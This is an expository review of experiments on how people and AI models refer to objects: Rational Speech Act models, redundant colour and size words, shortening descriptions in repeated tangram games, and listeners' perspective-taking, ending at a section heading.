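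In other scenes, listeners went against this reasoning. Given two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, a speaker who wants the mitt can say "mitt", so "blue" should suggest the boots. With equal priors, Frank and Goodman's formula gives the mitt only 24%. But the mitt stands out, and 69% of the salience group in the first experiment chose it. Using the measured priors raises the formula's prediction to 58%, while the literal listener predicts 69%. When listeners heard "blue", 79% chose the mitt. RSA favors the mitt here only because the prior outweighs its model of the speaker.

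Sikos and colleagues acknowledge that the prior may include some reasoning about speakers, because the salience group had to guess which object someone would want to talk about. They also tested α only at 0 and 1, so a model of a listener who reasons a little might fit better than either. They suggest that the two models could be reconciled, with RSA describing what an ideal listener would work out and the literal listener describing a shortcut that people often take.

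### When listeners do reason about the speaker

Frank and several colleagues conceded in 2016 that asking each person only one question removes much of the context that produces such inferences. In *Speak before you listen*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) therefore gave 120 people 42 questions each. Half played the speaker first, and the other half played the listener first.

People who had already been speakers more often chose the object that RSA favours, and did so reliably after both colour and shape words. Those who listened first showed no reliable preference for it, and answering more questions as a listener did not help. Among people who had spoken first, listeners' choices correlated at 0.98 with RSA and 0.80 with the literal listener. This version of RSA used the participants' actual word choices instead of the theoretical speaker. Sikos and colleagues speculate that playing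 the speaker teaches people what it means to be informative in the game.

What a listener should infer also depends on who the speaker is. Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, told participants that the speaker was a simple program that picks any true message at random. In a critical scene, the program might send "green" when there was a green square and a green triangle. It had no message for "square", so it always called the square "green", but it called the triangle "green" only half the time. The square is therefore twice as likely as the triangle to be the intended object, which gives it a probability of 2/3.

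Hardly any of the 79 people in the analysis worked this out. Most gave the two objects equal chances, and only one person consistently answered about 2/3 in the first round. Participants who had to list every message that fitted each object did no better. Yet in earlier versions of the game, most people favoured the square when they believed that another adult had chosen the message. People seem to consider what a sensible person would have said, but not to calculate how often each message would occur. RSA can't represent such a listener, because its pragmatic listener always does both.

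People also differ in how readily they make these inferences. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, found that logical reasoning and the ability to reason about other people's mental states predicted performance in reference games, but working memory did not. An average of 60% correct might therefore mean that everyone leans slightly towards the right object, or that a fifth of people work it out and the rest guess. Mayn also found that the pictures in several earlier studies had visual features that let people answer correctly without pragmatic reasoning, so those studies probably overstate how much people reason pragmatically.

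The speaker's half of the model has much stronger support. In the first experiment by Sikos and colleagues, 94% of speakers who had to identify the blue mitt said "mitt", and 90% of those who had to identify the green boot said "green". People choose informative words even in an unfamiliar game, but as listeners they often don't assume that others have done the same. Leaving out a word because the listener could infer it is therefore a considerable risk with a stranger, and a smaller one with someone who has given such instructions.

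### Language models as speakers and listeners

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests language models on a party game that allows a far wider choice of words. The speaker sees a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and a secret target number. She gives a short clue, and the listener guesses the number. When the target was 70, people's best clue was "early winter", and listeners guessed 76.3 on average.

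The researchers used 100 such problems and recruited 708 people. They tested several sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, as well as DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, so the results describe models from early 2025 and before. Each model answered immediately, reasoned step by step before answering, or supplied the probabilities for an RSA calculation.

As listeners, the largest models were nearly as accurate as people, and the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. Adding RSA did not significantly improve accuracy. One likely reason is that the models concentrated their guesses on a few numbers, while people's guesses were more spread out, so RSA had little to adjust. Another is that the models were often doing this kind of reasoning already, as their step-by-step answers frequently included other clues the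 speaker might have given. A model that is more certain than people are about what a clue means may be less likely to ask for clarification, even when the clue is ambiguous.

RSA helped much more when the models were speakers. In this version, the model proposes 32 clues and then, acting as a listener, estimates how likely each is to lead to the target. A program picks among them with odds proportional to

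(chance that the model would give the clue) × (chance that the model would guess the target from it).

On a scale from short to long with a target of 60, Qwen3 32B's immediate answer was the clue "jeans", which led people to guess 84.4 on average. With RSA it chose "novella", and they guessed 49.0. A person's clue, "Hollywood movie", led to an average guess of 59. The table shows how far guesses were from the target across all the problems, first with people as the listener and then with Qwen3 32B itself. Always guessing 50 would be wrong by about 25 points.

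| Source of the clue | Error with human listeners | Error with Qwen3 32B as listener |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, answering at once | 15.48 | 14.39 |
| Qwen3 32B, step by step | 14.23 | 12.25 |
| Qwen3 32B, at once, with RSA | 11.92 | 7.66 |
| Qwen3 32B, step by step, with RSA | 11.61 | 6.79 |
| People | 8.98 | 9.85 |

Qwen3's best clues beat people's when Qwen3 was the listener, but not when humans were. The researchers had warned that a model might be biased towards its own clues. The RSA version is especially prone to this bias because it selects clues that Qwen3 itself would interpret correctly, and human listeners don't share all of Qwen3's associations. The human clues also had an advantage because the researchers collected six for each problem, including one of their own, and kept the one that worked best with human listeners.

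Every problem was a single exchange, so neither side could learn from a misunderstanding. In the real game, people play many rounds together and learn how their partners think.

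## Colour and size experiments: why speakers say more than they need

Frank and Goodman's speakers could use only one word, but people who choose their own wording often say more than they need to. If a table holds a small blue pin, a big blue pin and a big red pin, "the small pin" is enough to pick out the first, yet many people ask for "the small blue pin". They seldom add an unneeded size word, and usually ask for "the red pin" rather than "the big red pin". Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) report in *When redundancy is useful* that speakers in an experiment by van Gompel and colleagues added an unneeded colour word 79% of the time and an unneeded size word 7% of the time.

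The basic RSA model can't explain this. Its literal listener is already certain of the target after "small", so adding "blue" gains the speaker nothing. If words take no effort, she has no reason to prefer either description, and if they take any, she should drop "blue". Some researchers, including Pechmann (1989) and Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006), concluded that speakers don't economise as Grice's second maxim says they should. Others think the extra word is useful. For anyone writing an instruction, the question is whether surplus words are wasted or are an easy way to avoid being misunderstood.

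### How often people add colour and size

In *Overspecification of color, pattern, and size*, Tarenskeen, Broersma and Geurts (2015) had 18 Dutch speakers tell an imaginary listener which of six garments to click on. Each garment was of a different kind, so the noun was always enough to identify it. The garments in a scene also differed in either colour (half blue, half green), pattern (half striped, half spotted) or size (half big, half small). Speakers mentioned colour in 55% of their descriptions, pattern in 42% and size in 1%.

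The rate for colour depends heavily on what else is in view. Koolen, Goudbeek and Krahmer (2013) showed people scenes of furniture. Speakers added an unneeded colour word 4% to 10% of the time when the pieces differed in few respects, and 18% to 28% of the time when they differed in more. (Degen and colleagues quote two slightly different sets of figures, and these ranges cover both.)

In *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, Rubio-Fernández (2016) isolated the effect of colour contrast. She showed 78 students a paper doll and asked them to request its clothes, one at a time, from displays of four different garments. Half of the students saw displays in four colours, and the other half saw displays of a single colour. She compared the results with those of a similar task with geometrical figures. The table gives the share of requests that included an unneeded colour word.

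| Display | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes in four colours | 95% | 59% |
| Clothes in one colour | 37% | 5% |
| Figures in several colours | 46% | 14% |
| Figures in one colour | 0% | not reported |

Colour can't help anyone find a blue dress among other blue clothes, so the 37% needs a separate explanation. Rubio-Fernández suggests that colour matters so much for clothes that English speakers routinely mention it.

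*Over-specification of small, borderline cardinalities and color in referential communication* describes an earlier finding that people add unneeded small numbers even more often than unneeded colours. When they see two cups, three plates and four spoons, they ask for "two cups" when "the cups" would do.

### Words that fit more or less well

Degen and colleagues kept the RSA speaker but changed what words mean to the literal listener. A word now fits an object to some degree between 0 and 1, rather than being either true or false of it. They argue that size words fit less reliably than colour words, because whether a pin is "small" depends on what it is compared with, while people can judge whether it is blue by looking only at the pin.

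In their illustration, a size word has a fit of 0.8 to objects it describes and 0.2 to those it doesn't, and a colour word has fits of 0.99 and 0.01. The fit of a two-word description is the product of the fits of its words. The priors are equal, and the literal listener turns fits into probabilities as in the basic model.

Take the small blue pin again, with a big blue pin and a big red pin as distractors. After "small", the probability of the target is

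0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67.

For "small blue", the target's fit is 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, the big blue pin's is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198, and the big red pin's is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The probability of the target rises to

0.792 ÷ (0.792 + 0.198 + 0.002) = 0.80.

"Blue" helps because a listener who is unsure what counts as small can at least exclude the red pin.

If the distractors are instead a small red pin and a big red pin, colour alone is enough to identify the target. "Blue" gives the target a probability of 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.98, and adding "small" raises it only to 0.792 ÷ (0.792 + 0.008 + 0.002) = 0.99. The unneeded size word therefore adds about 0.01 bits of information, compared with about 0.26 bits for the unneeded colour word in the first scene.

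These numbers follow from the formula that Degen and colleagues state, but the table in their paper lists different ones. In the table, adding colour when size is enough raises the value from 0.48 to 0.50, and adding size when colour is enough lowers it from 0.57 to 0.52. Those values result from applying the exponential function to each fit before dividing by the total, a step that isn't in the stated formula and that makes an unneeded size word slightly harmful instead of slightly helpful. With α at 30 and no word cost, the table's values lead the speaker to add colour 79% of the time and size 7% of the time, while the stated formula gives over 99% and 56%. Degen and colleagues chose the fit values to match van Gompel's results, so the table's agreement with those results isn't evidence for the model. The stated formula can still match people's behaviour if the extra word takes some effort.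 With α at 23 and a word cost of 0.12, it gives rates of 80% and 7%. Speakers add colour more often than size under either version, but the claim that the model can produce this pattern without a word cost seems to depend on the additional step.

The model also explains why variety in the scene matters. Suppose the small blue pin is among four big ones. The stated formula gives it a probability of 0.5 when the speaker says only "small". Adding "blue" raises that probability to 0.80 if only one of the big pins is blue, but leaves it at 0.5 if all four are.

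Degen and colleagues tested this with 58 pairs of people communicating over online chat. The speaker saw which object was the target and described it so that the listener could click on it. The objects appeared in different places on the two screens, so phrases like "the left one" could not identify the target. Each scene contained three to five objects of one kind, and one property, either size or colour, was enough to identify the target. In 2,076 descriptions, speakers added an unneeded colour word far more often than an unneeded size word. They added colour more often when more of the distractors differed from the target in colour. They also added size more often when more distractors differed in size, but this effect was much smaller.

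When Degen and colleagues fitted the model to these choices, its predictions correlated at 0.99 with the average rates in each type of scene, and at 0.85 when they looked at each kind of object separately. The best-fitting reliability values were 0.88 for colour and 0.79 for size, with word costs close to zero. But they estimated all five of the model's adjustable numbers from the choices it was meant to explain, so the correlation shows that a difference in reliability could produce the pattern, but isn't independent evidence that people find "small" less reliable than "blue".

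Their second experiment comes closer to an independent test. They asked separate groups of people how typical an object was of a description, and used these ratings as fit values. A yellow banana scored 0.98 as a "banana", a brown one 0.66 and a blue one 0.42, while the blue one scored 0.92 as a "blue banana". Adding the colour therefore improves the fit much more for the blue banana than for the yellow one. Another 61 pairs played the game with seven kinds of fruit and vegetable in usual and unusual colours. The less typical the object, the more often speakers mentioned its colour, whether or not they needed to. They sometimes called a yellow banana just "the banana" when the scene also contained an oddly coloured one, presumably trusting the listener to pick the ordinary one.

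The best version of the model combined the ratings with fitted values for colour words and nouns. Its predictions for individual objects had a correlation of 0.94 with what people said, while the ratings alone gave a lower correlation.

The third experiment concerned nouns. The 116 people from the first one also described objects such as a dalmatian, which a speaker can call "the dalmatian", "the dog" or "the animal". Only "the dalmatian" is enough when the scene also contains a greyhound, but any of the three will do when the other objects are a shirt and a biscuit. People used words as general as "animal" in less than 2% of 1,872 descriptions. They preferred the most specific word only when another object of the same basic kind was present, and they were more likely to use a short specific word such as "pug" than a long one such as "chihuahua". The model's accuracy came almost entirely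 from typicality ratings, though it also needed a penalty for longer words. Its predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.86 for individual targets and 0.95 averaged over targets, but it predicted somewhat too many specific words.

One strength of the theory is that it covers adjectives and nouns with one idea. But Degen and colleagues didn't test its main rival, van Gompel's PRO model, on the same data. In that model, a speaker first selects a property that is enough to identify the object, then sometimes adds another one she favours. Degen and colleagues also leave open what the fit values represent. One candidate is how much people agree about a word, since they disagree more about what is big than about what is red. But people agree even more about what is wooden or plastic, yet speakers add unneeded material words only about as often as size words.

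If the theory is right, an extra word protects against misunderstanding, and it helps most when the word it accompanies is vague. Suppose the office manager wants to erase the backups from 2023, which are the only ones she would call old. If she says "Delete the old backups, the ones from 2023", the year is redundant by her own standard, but it protects her if the assistant counts different backups as old. Adding "the old ones" to "Delete the 2023 backups" helps very little, because the year was already clear.

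### Speaking early, habit and search

Pechmann attributed the extra words to speakers starting to talk before they have looked over the whole scene, as in Dale and Reiter's example of the white bird. A speaker can say "blue" while still checking what else she needs to say, but she can't say "small" until she has compared the pins. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka's eye-tracking results fit this explanation. Speakers often began a colour word before looking at the object that made it necessary, but rarely did so with a size word.

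Tarenskeen and colleagues object that if people say the colour first and notice the size later, they should often say "the blue small pin". Pechmann's Dutch speakers sometimes did, but in later studies English and German speakers added many unneeded colour words and almost never put them before size. Perhaps they choose the colour early and hold it back until its usual place in the phrase. Rubio-Fernández adds that a speaker can take in four objects at a glance, so the need to start speaking early can't explain extra words in scenes that small.

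On Pechmann's account, a speaker who hasn't finished checking includes the extra word in case there is a second small pin. Someone typing an instruction has time to check first, and once she knows that only one file matches, she no longer has that reason to add the word. But she may never open the other folders, and then she is in the same position as Pechmann's speakers.

Speakers also say more than they need out of habit. In the garment experiment, most speakers either included an attribute nearly every time or left it out nearly every time, switching in fewer than 10% of trials. Tarenskeen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 54 new people, each of whom saw scenes that varied in only one attribute. Unneeded colour words rose to 79%, though this rise fell just short of statistical significance, and pattern words dropped from 42% to 13%. People in the first experiment seem to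 have mentioned stripes and spots partly because they had got used to mentioning colour. Speakers didn't add more size words when the size contrast was larger, but they did when some trials required them to mention size.

People also write more redundant descriptions when their partner does. In three experiments described in *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), participants copied a computer's redundancy as readily as a person's. In one of the three, they were also more redundant overall when they believed they were writing to a computer.

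A word that a speaker includes out of habit may still help, but it doesn't show that she saw a risk of misunderstanding. A pragmatic listener who looks for a reason behind it may infer one she didn't have.

Rubio-Fernández's explanation is that colour words help the listener search. A person who hears "the blue cup" can look for something blue before hearing the noun, which saves time if only one thing in view is blue. This would explain why people mention colour more in colourful scenes. It also predicts the gap between languages. Spanish puts the colour after the noun ("la taza azul"), so the listener may have found the cup before hearing its colour.

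In a second experiment, she tested whether speakers have the listener in mind. Twenty-nine Spanish speakers described one of 12 different objects in a grid. Half of them first read a false warning that earlier participants had caused confusion by overlooking a second object of the same kind. The warning didn't mention colour, but it raised the share of descriptions that included an unusual colour, as in "the pink banana", from 14% to 67%. Speakers still never mentioned ordinary colours, such as a brown dog's. If the warning had only made people wordier, they should have added ordinary colours too. They seem to have realised that someone told to find a banana would look for something yellow.

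If that is the reason, an extra word can be worth including even when the listener would choose correctly without it, because it saves them effort. In "Fix the typo in the introduction, in the docs folder", the folder name is unnecessary if the project has only one introduction, but it helps a colleague who doesn't know the project find the file sooner. It helps less if the listener is a program that can search every file name at once.

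### Whether the listener gains

Unneeded words sped listeners up in some experiments and slowed them down in others. Rubio-Fernández reports that listeners in her eye-tracking study found the target faster when the instruction included an unneeded colour word, in every type of display. Degen and colleagues cite two other teams that found extra words sped listeners up. But Engelhardt, Demiral and Ferreira (2011) found that extra words slowed listeners down, as did Davies and Katsos (2013) in one of their experiments.

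Differences between the scenes probably explain much of the conflict. Engelhardt's team showed only two shapes at a time, which left little to search. Rubio-Fernández found that speakers facing two shapes never add the size and add the colour less than 25% of the time, so the descriptions Engelhardt's team used would have sounded odd. With larger displays, her speakers added both colour and size more than 60% of the time, so size words aren't always rare. Davies and Katsos deliberately picked objects that people name without an adjective.

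Degen and colleagues suggest that an extra word helps when the listener would expect a speaker to use it in that scene, and slows the listener down when it is unexpected. They present this as speculation that still needs systematic testing. It is consistent with the two-shape study, in which unneeded size words delayed listeners more than unneeded colour words. Extra detail would therefore be more likely to help in an instruction that must single out one file among hundreds than in one that picks between two.

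In all three experiments by Degen and colleagues, listeners picked the wrong object less than 1% of the time. With so few mistakes to prevent, extra words in such games can mainly save time, whereas in an instruction to delete files they can do more to prevent mistakes.

### Vision-language models as speakers

Vision-language models take images as well as text. When they describe an object for someone else to find, they include far more detail than people do but still leave out what the listener needs.

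For *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) collected 1,485 photographs, each with one marked object, and asked people and models to describe the object so that someone else could pick it out. Other people then saw the photograph without the mark and tried to click on the object described. They succeeded with 89% of the descriptions people wrote and 92% of those people spoke. They succeeded with 60% of the descriptions from the best model, GPT-4o, released in 2024. The other models, including MiniCPM-V, CogVLM and several sizes of LLaVA, ranged from 4% to 52%.

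GPT-4o could usually recognise the object. Listeners using its descriptions found the object 83% of the time when it was the only one of its kind in the photograph, but only 48% of the time when there were others. With descriptions written by people, their success rate fell only from 91% to 88%. For one photograph of several chocolate cookies, people wrote "the largest cookie", while GPT-4o mentioned the target's crackled surface and the checkered cloth beneath it, which fitted more than one cookie.

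Ma and colleagues also took the descriptions that successfully identified the object and had people mark which words helped. About 90% of GPT-4o's words didn't help, compared with 7% of the words that people wrote. When the prompt asked for the shortest description that would still work, GPT-4o's share of unhelpful words fell to 53%, but its success rate also fell, from 60% to 52%, and more of its descriptions fitted several objects. GPT-4o evidently did not reliably distinguish the words that mattered from those that didn't, and cut some of both.

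Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tried to teach a model the difference. They trained a copy of Molmo-7B, a small model with public weights, to predict where a person would look after each word of a description. They then trained Molmo as a speaker, using this simulated listener to reward it in various ways. For comparison, they trained other speakers with an ordinary listener model that only pointed to an object. Human listeners heard the descriptions read aloud by a speech program and clicked on what they thought was the target. The table shows the average number of words, how often the majority of three listeners clicked correctly, and how long correct listeners took from the start of the speech.

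| Speaker | Words | Correct | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B before this training | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| Rewarded for words that moved the predicted gaze closer | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 |
| Rewarded if the predicted gaze ever reached the target | 9.5 | 80.0% | 7.0 |
| Rewarded only if the ordinary listener model found the target | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 |
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 |

The first reward removed nearly three-quarters of Molmo's words without making it any less successful, so most of them had been unnecessary. Rewarding success alone raised the model's success rate by almost 11 percentage points but made it wordier. The extra words did reduce the risk of failure, but inefficiently. People succeeded more often with less than a fifth as many words, frequently by giving a position, such as "bowl on bottom left".

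More recent and much larger models are accurate but still wordy by default. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) paired two copies of GPT-5.2, or two of GPT-5.5, to put pictures of 12 baskets in the right order. One copy described the baskets and the other picked them out of a set of 18. When the prompt asked for informative but concise messages, the pairs were highly accurate but used an average of 1,251 words per round with GPT-5.2 and 710 with GPT-5.5. A second prompt that insisted on very short descriptions cut these averages by 63% and 76% respectively.

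Final-round accuracy under the second prompt was 97.5% for GPT-5.5 and 92.5% for GPT-5.2. The two prompts also differed in required format and in how the partners were to interact, so the demand for brevity may not explain the whole reduction. In the less accurate sessions, some shortened labels no longer ruled out every distractor. For example, "dark round basket" could fit more than one of the 18.

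## The tangram experiments: how shared history shortens descriptions

People who have talked about something before can refer to it in far fewer words. Psychologists study this with repeated reference games, in which a speaker describes the same objects to the same listener over several rounds. The objects are usually abstract figures without ordinary names, so each pair has to come up with its own names for them.

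*Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) describes early versions of these experiments, which Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer ran in the 1960s. The speaker had four odd drawings in a certain order, and the listener had to arrange the same drawings in that order from the speaker's descriptions. One speaker first called a drawing "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". In later rounds this became "the inverted martini glass", then "the martini glass", and finally "the martini".

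Dale and Reiter's algorithms would give the same description in every round, because the drawings never change. People's descriptions get shorter, and this seems to depend on the listener's responses. In the 1966 experiment, some speakers had a partner who could say "uh-huh" or "which one?", while others spoke into a tape recorder for someone to hear later. With a responsive partner, the average description fell from ten words to two. Clark and Bangerter report that without feedback, descriptions did not shorten at all. Galati and Brennan (2010) make the weaker claim that people shorten substantially less when they address a tape recorder or a silent or imaginary listener. Either way, practice explains at most part of the effect, since the people with tape recorders practised too.

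### One figure over six rounds

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) used 12 tangrams, silhouettes built from the seven pieces of a Chinese puzzle. Eight pairs of students took part, with a screen between the two partners. The speaker's cards lay in a target order, the listener rearranged an identical set to match, and they could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, and overall the students put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

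Speakers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. The table shows one speaker's descriptions of one figure. The speaker never explained the wording choices, so the last column is an interpretation based on Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's theory.

| Round | Description | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" | The listener being able to see the likeness |
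| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" | The listener having accepted the likeness in round 1, with a questioning tone in case they have forgotten |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" | The listener having recognised it in round 2, so there is no need to check |
| 4 and 5 | "the ice skater" | The skating likeness having worked three times, so the arms can go |
| 6 | "The ice skater", without "the next one's" | The routine of taking the figures in order |

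Another speaker called the same figure a ballerina. One pair never agreed on how to see a different figure and ended up calling it "your monk and my machine-gun".

Descriptions also shortened within each round, because the listener had fewer figures left to place. Identifying the first of the 12 figures took log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, and the last needed no description at all. In the first round, descriptions shortened by 4.6 words with each position. In the sixth, they shortened by only 0.4 words, although the number of candidates fell just as fast. This is partly because short names leave less to cut, but the drop also shrank relative to the average description. Across all 12 positions, it was about 51 words in the first round, when the average was 41, and about 4 words in the sixth, when the average was 8. Once a pair had a name for a figure, they mostly used it regardless of how many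 other figures remained.

Clark and Bangerter call such an agreement a conceptual pact, because the pair agree on a way of seeing the thing as well as a name for it. They describe an experiment by Brennan and Clark in which people who had to tell three shoes apart called one of them "the dress shoe". When it later appeared as the only shoe, most of them still called it that, although "the shoe" would have been enough. They tended to drop the extra word with a new partner, which suggests that some overspecification comes from keeping to an earlier agreement.

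A pact may also help with things the pair has never discussed. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), pairs played five rounds with ten tangrams. Before and after the game, each person also described 20 other tangrams alone. The pairs' conventions carried over to these new figures.

### Proposing a description and accepting it

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening by treating reference as collaborative. The speaker proposes a description, and the listener accepts it by saying "okay" or just letting the conversation continue. If the listener can't accept it, one of them corrects it, adds to it or replaces it until both are satisfied. In later rounds, the speaker can start from the description they both accepted.

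One speaker offered "the rabbit", heard a hesitant "uh" and added that the rabbit was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. Another described a figure as a person carrying something like an upside-down hat. The listener asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left, and the speaker used that name in the next round. In the first round, a simple description from the speaker and an "okay" from the listener were enough for only 18% of the figures. By the sixth round they were enough for 84%, which largely explains why speakers used fewer words.

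Speakers could avoid many repairs by planning a better description, but they have little time and often don't know what the listener will recognise. Offering a rough description and letting the listener point out what is missing can take less work overall. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs therefore argue that speakers and listeners minimise their combined effort, whereas older theories had speakers looking for the shortest adequate phrase. On this view, the office manager can reasonably begin with "Delete the old backups" if the assistant will reply "The ones on the laptop?", but the same instruction is dangerous if the assistant starts deleting without asking.

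A listener who says "okay" may not have understood. The speaker and listener aim only for an understanding good enough for their current purposes, and the listener may pretend to understand to save effort or avoid looking incompetent.

### The same words for a different listener

If a description works because two people have agreed on it, someone who only overhears it should understand it less well. Schober and Clark (1989) tested this in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*. While a speaker and a listener played the tangram game, a third person tried to arrange the same figures by listening to them. In one version the overhearer worked from a recording, and in another all three were in the same room. Overhearers heard every word but made significantly more mistakes than the listeners. As *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) summarises their explanation, the people in a conversation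 build their understanding together, while overhearers only receive the result. Overhearers can't stop the speaker when they are lost, so they depend on the listener to ask for help at the same point.

Speakers adjust their descriptions to the history they share with a listener. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, had speakers play six rounds with one listener and then six more with another. They varied what the second listener had been doing during the first six rounds, with eight groups in each condition. The table shows the average number of words speakers used per figure.

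| Second listener during the first game | Last round with first listener | First round with second listener |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the speaker and saw the figures | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched and listened by video from the next room | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Sat in the room and listened, but could not see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Did something unrelated elsewhere | 8.2 | 30.4 |

Hearing the names without seeing the figures did not help listeners. Speakers used even more words with these listeners than with complete newcomers, but took about the same time.

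The silent companion and the video viewer had the same information, and the speaker knew it. Yet the first round took 128 seconds with the viewer and only 70 with the companion. The difference in words fell just short of statistical significance, and the viewers' groups came from a different university. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that the companion counted as part of the conversation because the speaker could see him following it and both of them knew that. Common ground requires this mutual awareness as well as shared information.

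However, speakers may underestimate how well newcomers can understand them. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025), 60 outsiders read typed conversations from the first and last rounds of 40 tangram games, in random order. They picked the right figure out of 12 in 62% of cases, compared with 8.3% by guessing. They did best when the players' wording resembled that of other groups.

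Outsiders did not find the first-round descriptions clearly easier than the last-round ones in this experiment, and found them only slightly easier in a second. The pairs' private shorthand was therefore not the outsiders' main difficulty. They were also reading descriptions shaped by other people's questions and answers, and they couldn't ask questions themselves. Boyce and colleagues cite earlier studies in which outsiders did better when they followed a game from the beginning or heard the descriptions in their original order, so history helps even people who took no part in it.

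The same words can thus be enough for one listener but not for another, as when a new assistant could not tell what the manager meant by "the usual". Giving the new assistant the old messages would help, but they contain answers only to the questions that the previous assistant asked.

### A larger replication and a model of the learning

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the tangram game online, using the 1986 figures. Their main analysis covers 83 pairs, who typed to each other and learned after each choice whether it was right. Descriptions again became shorter, though people used fewer words from the start, probably because they were typing. In the first round, 75% of listeners sent at least one message, and about half of all listeners' messages contained a question mark. In the last round, only 4% of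 listeners sent a message.

In the larger sample, speakers shortened their descriptions by dropping whole clauses and modifiers together, often leaving an adjective and a noun, rather than by losing words at random. Pairs were more likely to keep words they had first used mostly for one figure than words they had used for several, as speakers should if they want a description to distinguish one figure from the others. Different pairs settled on very different names, but each pair then stuck to its own.

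Speakers also responded to mistakes. They shortened a description less if the listener had just picked the wrong figure. But one result doesn't obviously favour the collaborative account. In the first round, listeners who sent a message about a figure chose wrongly 20% of the time, and those who stayed silent 23%, a difference that could easily be chance. Hawkins and colleagues point out that listeners may have sent more messages about the harder figures, which would hide any benefit of sending them.

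That paper doesn't argue for a particular theory, but Hawkins later developed one with another team. Their model, Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference (CHAI), extends the basic RSA model, in which both sides know what every word means. Boyce and colleagues explain that in CHAI, both sides are uncertain what words mean to each other and update their beliefs after every exchange.

As a made-up example, suppose a speaker thinks "the ice skater" would lead a stranger to the right figure half the time, and that mentioning the arms would raise this to 75%. The extra 25 percentage points probably make the arms worth mentioning. After a successful round, the listener knows which figure she calls an ice skater, and she now thinks the name alone will work 95% of the time. Mentioning the arms can add at most 5 points, so she leaves them out. With a new listener, she again expects the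 name alone to work about half the time, so she mentions the arms again.

CHAI predicts that a speaker with a new listener will lengthen her descriptions, but not to their original length, because the model treats each person's meanings as small variations on a general one. Success with one listener is therefore weak evidence that a name will work for others. In the newcomer condition of the 1992 experiment, speakers started with 40.7 words per figure for the first listener and 30.4 for the second, which fits this prediction. It also fits Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's simpler explanation, that the speakers had already worked out how to see the figures and didn't have to do it again.

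### Whether AI models use a shared history

Models can partly understand other people's conventions. Boyce and colleagues gave the descriptions from the tangram games to CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP picked the right figure 31% of the time, and a small network trained to adjust its scores raised this to 55%. CLIP scored each description separately, so these results show how much is understandable without any history. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) adds the history, comparing models with human outsiders on ten tangram games with the earlier exchanges presented in their original order, backwards or mixed up. It finds that this context affects how the models interpret a description.

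Getting models to shorten their own descriptions has been harder. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested several leading image-capable models of the time. Some could follow a partner's descriptions as they got shorter, but none shortened its own without being told to. Even heavy-handed prompting worked only for some, such as GPT-4. The much newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were also wordy in the basket game until they were told to be brief.

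A model can also do well in these games without keeping track of its partner. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares AI agents with 42 pairs of people who took turns describing tangram pieces. The agents succeeded without forming conceptual pacts, which are agreements with a particular partner about what to call something. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will notice when a new user doesn't understand a name it shares with a previous one.

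Models can be trained to shorten their descriptions in this way. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had models play repeated reference games with each other, without any new human data, and trained them to be both successful and brief. For the tangram games they used Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model with public weights. When the trained models described photographs and tangrams to people, their messages shortened by up to 41% over a game while success rose by 15%, and the people responded faster. Training for success alone or for brevity alone didn't produce conventions. A model needs both rewards to have a reason to drop only the words its partner no longer needs.

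## The hidden-object experiments: when speaker and listener see different things

In the tangram games, both partners saw the same figures and had to agree on names for them. In the experiments in this section, the objects have ordinary names, but the listener can see some that the speaker can't. The same phrase may then pick out one object for the speaker and a different one for the listener.

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) placed an upright rack of 16 slots between two people. The speaker, called the director, told the listener which objects to move. Some slots were closed on the director's side, so only the listener could see into them. In one arrangement, the rack held three candles, with the smallest in a slot closed to the director, and the director asked for "the small candle".

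| | Director's view | Listener's view |
|---|---|---|
| Candles | Medium, large | Small, medium, large |
| What "the candle" fits | Two candles | Three candles |
| What "the small candle" picks out | The medium candle | The small candle |

If the director had said "the candle", the listener would have noticed that it fitted several objects and could have asked which one. But "the small candle" picks out a single object for the listener, so if he checks only for that, he will move the wrong candle. To avoid the mistake, he has to remember which candles the director can see.

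### How often the hidden object misled listeners

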